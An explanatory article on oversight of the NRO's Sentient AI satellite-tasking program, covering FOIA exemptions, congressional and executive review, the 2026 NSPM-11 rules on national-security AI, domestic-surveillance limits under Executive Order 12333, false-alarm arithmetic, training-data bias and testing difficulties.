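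The planned items closely resemble descriptions of Sentient from ten years earlier. The NRO's 2016 talking points already described Sentient as identifying gaps in its information and arranging collection to fill them. If Sentient had been doing this routinely across the whole fleet, Scolese would have had less reason to present it as a goal in 2026. However, the new tools might extend or replace an older, smaller-scale system, and an unclassified speech would probably leave out the most capable classified systems.

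Scolese cited the Red Dot program as an early example of automatic data fusion. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it combined intercepted signals and satellite images to locate probable roadside bombs, and the NRO warned troops in near real time. Scolese credits the program with saving "countless lives." The NRO has made no comparable public claim for Sentient.

The name Sentient does not appear in Scolese's 2026 speech, the NRO's summaries or the 2025 Breaking Defense report. The most recent official text that includes it appears to be the June 2022 release. It is unknown whether the NRO built parts of Sentient into the tools of 2025 and 2026, kept it running separately under the same or another name, or ended it.

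## Who oversees Sentient, and what can outsiders check?

Members of Congress, inspectors and other officials with security clearances can examine Sentient in secret. Everyone else depends on what the NRO releases, and US law gives the agency unusually broad grounds for withholding information.

### What the NRO can withhold

The deletions in the communications plan for Sentient carry the FOIA exemption codes (b)(1) and (b)(3), often together. The NRO (2024) explained that (b)(1) covers properly classified information and (b)(3) covers information that another law protects. The (b)(3) code doesn't identify the other law, but the NRO cited section 424 of title 10 of the U.S. Code in that explanation, which was part of a letter to John Greenewald, who runs The Black Vault, about records on unidentified aerial objects.

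Under that section, the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of organizational and personnel information* (2023), no other law can force the NRO to disclose its organization, any of its functions, or the number, names, titles and pay of its staff. "Any function" could cover almost everything Sentient does, and the NRO can withhold the information even if it isn't secret. Two tables in the communications plan are marked "unclassified", yet the NRO removed parts of both under (b)(3). Where a deletion has both codes, the NRO could declassify the passage and still withhold it.

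*Operational files of the National Reconnaissance Office*, a section of the U.S. Code, allows the agency's director to exempt from FOIA searches any files on how technical systems collect foreign intelligence. Requesters don't get even redacted pages from exempted files, because the agency doesn't search them. The NRO clearly searched some files on Sentient, but outsiders don't know whether it left others out of the search.

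A requester can sue, but the judge reads any classified evidence in private and decides the facts, as far as possible, from sworn written statements. The requester also loses most of the usual rights to demand evidence from the NRO. However, the NRO must search even its exempt files for information on the specific subject of an official investigation into improper conduct, including one by its own inspector general.

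The NRO defends its secrecy by arguing that adversaries who learned its methods could counter them. Karen Furgerson, the agency's spokesperson, told Scoles that disclosure brings a "high risk" of this. That is a strong reason to withhold details such as which signs trigger a picture. The invented missile unit, for example, could keep its radios quiet if it knew that their signals would trigger one. The argument is weaker for general figures, such as the share of alerts that turn out to be false. The unit would learn little from that figure about what to hide, though a very high share might embolden it.

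Steven Aftergood, who researches government secrecy, was more concerned with who checks the program. He told Scoles that Sentient's sponsors should not be "asking and answering by themselves" questions about its biases and about who validates its conclusions. The NRO could meet this objection without publishing anything by letting people with clearances but no stake in the program test Sentient.

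### Congress, inspectors and the executive branch

Congress has better access than the public. Section 424 makes an exception for information provided to Congress, and *Executive Order 12333* (1981), the basic presidential directive on US intelligence, requires agency heads to cooperate with congressional oversight. Congress also controls the NRO's budget, so its committees can ask for test results and cut funding if the NRO doesn't provide them.

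Most of what the public knows about Sentient's dealings with Congress comes from the program itself. In its communications plan, the NRO aims to sustain a "positive perception" of the program, "obtain the support of Congressional staff and members," and offer them regular updates. The schedule includes interviews to gather feedback from "staffers," apparently those in Congress. The plan has a page headed "Evaluation," but it contains a timetable for informing each audience.

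Briefings and interviews are evidence of contact with the program, but to evaluate Sentient independently, congressional staff would have to examine its raw results or have someone outside the program test it. They may have done so in private.

The NRO has its own inspector general, who can investigate its programs. The readable text of the communications plan and the "Challenge Themes" memo doesn't mention an audit of Sentient, but there was little reason for either to cover one. An audit of a classified program would probably be classified too.

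Several executive branch offices share responsibility for oversight. The NRO planned to keep the president's staff and budget office informed about Sentient. Under Executive Order 12333, as amended in 2008, the Attorney General must approve the procedures for handling information about US persons (chiefly citizens and permanent residents). The Director of National Intelligence sets collection priorities and resolves conflicts over tasking national satellites, except where the Secretary of Defense has that authority.

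Software that moves a satellite from one target to another is settling a conflict between requests. If Sentient does this in live operation, someone presumably set limits on which requests it can override, but those limits aren't public.

### AI rules in late 2026

The rules for AI in national security changed in June 2026. Until then, agencies worked under the Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (October 2024), known as NSM-25. Detailed requirements were in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which banned some uses of AI, identified high-impact uses that needed closer scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk. The privacy group EPIC summarizes these requirements in *White House Publishes National Security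 Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

President Trump signed the replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on 5 June. It rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance," which evidently includes the framework, because the Biden White House wrote it to fulfill part of NSM-25.

NSPM-11 requires national security agencies to use AI that is reliable and controllable, forbids them to use it for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities," and holds agency heads responsible. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action as needed. Having a person review Sentient's decisions afterwards might satisfy that definition, so the memorandum doesn't clearly require anyone to approve a tasking order in advance.

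The memorandum gave officials 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems, along with a classified annex. They do not appear to have published the policy. They also had until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing AI, but the memorandum does not specify how much of those methods will be made public.

EPIC objects that NSPM-11 contains no equivalent of the 2024 framework. It also criticizes the memorandum for referring to the privacy of "American citizens," because constitutional and privacy protections also cover US persons who are not citizens.

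Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz assess the memorandum separately in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change, since both administrations wanted human officials to remain accountable for AI. But he doubts people will trust this White House to carry out such a policy. Nguyen, the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, points out that the memorandum doesn't settle who decides what counts as unlawful surveillance. He wants Congress to decide.

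### Could Sentient watch people in the United States?

The most relevant existing rule is in Executive Order 12333, which lets intelligence agencies collect, keep or share information about US persons only under procedures that the Attorney General has approved. The order requires those procedures to allow ten kinds of information, including information "acquired by overhead reconnaissance not directed at specific United States persons."

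If a satellite photographs a border region and the picture happens to include an American's farm, a provision in the NRO's procedures lets it keep and share the picture because the farmer wasn't the target. This applies whichever side of the border the farm is on. The provision wouldn't cover a picture that someone ordered to find out what the farmer was doing.

Other parts of the order are more restrictive. Agencies such as the NRO can't collect foreign intelligence inside the United States to learn about the domestic activities of US persons. Within the country, they also have to use the least intrusive techniques feasible.

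Automation makes "directed at" harder to apply. Suppose Sentient cues a satellite to follow a truck because it is moving oddly, and the truck belongs to a US citizen whom no official chose as a target. The people who write mission threads would need a rule for this case, and the public doesn't know whether they have one.

Aftergood takes a stricter view than the overhead reconnaissance provision alone would support. He told Scoles that under existing law, reconnaissance driven by Sentient "should not be taking place within the US." If it were, he said, it would raise immediate questions about how the NRO used and stored what it collected. There may be legitimate exceptions. Scolese said in his May 2026 speech that the NRO supports first responders, who could plausibly want pictures of an American flood or wildfire.

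When Scoles asked about domestic surveillance, the NRO's spokesperson said the agency follows Executive Order 12333 and other applicable laws. This doesn't reveal whether Sentient has ever directed a satellite at a US location, since some pictures of US territory would be legal. Scoles also notes that the NRO, unlike the CIA and the National Security Agency, has largely avoided major domestic spying scandals.

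The NRO memo "Challenge Themes" complains that analysts lack good access to "activity related to US based citizens." The complaint doesn't prove that Sentient uses such data, but the memo treats this gap and similar ones as impediments to "connecting the dots," without noting that some may exist to protect people's privacy.

Commercial pictures raise a separate problem because private satellite companies don't have to follow Executive Order 12333 and can photograph almost anywhere. By 2019 the NRO had contracts with Maxar, Planet and BlackSky. Scoles asks whether the agency could buy a picture of a house that it couldn't deliberately photograph with its own satellites.

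The order would apply even if the NRO bought the picture, because it also restricts keeping and sharing information about US persons. But the order allows agencies to collect publicly available information, and a picture that anyone can buy might qualify. Aftergood says the NRO's use of purchased data should still be "mission-oriented" and that agencies are "not supposed to be snooping for snooping's sake."

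It is still unknown whether Sentient uses commercial data, and the question has become more important since 2019. Scolese said in 2026 that the agency had increased its use of commercial capabilities and set up an office to integrate them.

### False alarms and bias

Aftergood also asked how often Sentient would "send our billion-dollar satellites on a wild goose chase." The NRO has not published a false alarm rate, but an invented one shows how quickly small errors add up. Suppose Sentient monitored all 750,000 entities in the agencies' database and raised a false alarm for just 0.1 percent of them each day:

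750,000 × 0.001 = 750 false alarms a day

If an analyst needed ten minutes to check each false alarm, 750 a day would take 125 hours, or a full working day for about 16 people. If Sentient ordered a new picture to check each one, it would use 750 pictures a day on false alarms. Even if 10 real events also happened that day and Sentient caught them all, only about 1.3 percent of the 760 alerts would be real. The NRO could make the software less sensitive, but the software would then miss more real events.

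Errors can also come from the data used to train the software. Scott Herman, BlackSky's chief technology officer, gave Scoles the example of an algorithm trained only on images of radio towers in full sunlight. It may learn that a dark shadow is part of a tower and fail to recognize a tower on a cloudy day. Military software trained on images of missile launchers in deserts might likewise miss them in snow.

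Scoles also mentions a predictive policing system in New Orleans whose data, according to some reports, unfairly targeted minorities. Satellites that follow a model's forecasts could produce a similar distortion. If Sentient predicted trouble in one region and photographed it more often, it would find more unusual activity there because it had more pictures. Unless the software corrected for the extra pictures, that activity would seem to justify taking even more.

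The NRO replies that people monitor the system's performance. Furgerson described Sentient to Scoles as "human-aided machine-to-machine learning." Analysts who receive alerts can catch many false alarms and report them. They are much less likely to notice events Sentient misses, because they get no alert and perhaps no picture. Some scheduled collection would help the NRO estimate how many events Sentient misses.

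### Which parts can the NRO test?

In his speech, Scolese said that verifying tasking algorithms is "straightforward," or "relatively easy" in the spoken version quoted in Breaking Defense's *AI ‘explainability’ is a ‘major concern’ for National Reconnaissance Office*, because the agency can test them and compare the results with its requirements. If someone requests a picture of a port before noon, testers can check whether the software chose a suitable satellite and whether the picture arrived in time. Scolese added that it is still hard to prove that an AI system found the best possible solution.

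Data fusion is much harder to test because the NRO often combines data in real time, before anyone knows the right answer, and some of the measurements are unclear because an adversary is hiding something. If the software concludes that a radio signal and a blurred vehicle belong to the same missile unit, there may be no independent record to check that conclusion against.

Scolese therefore wants analysts to be able to see how a model reached its conclusion, but he called this "still an open area of research." For now, he said, the NRO relies on testing, continuous monitoring and documentation of how each system was developed. It is also expanding a computing facility where staff can try out AI models from the agency and its contractors, and he asked companies to help with the testing.

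Sentient's tasking software is easy to test, but it depends on analysis of fused data, which is hard to test. The software could pass every test, choosing the right satellite and getting a sharp picture on time, and still photograph the wrong place because the analysis was mistaken.
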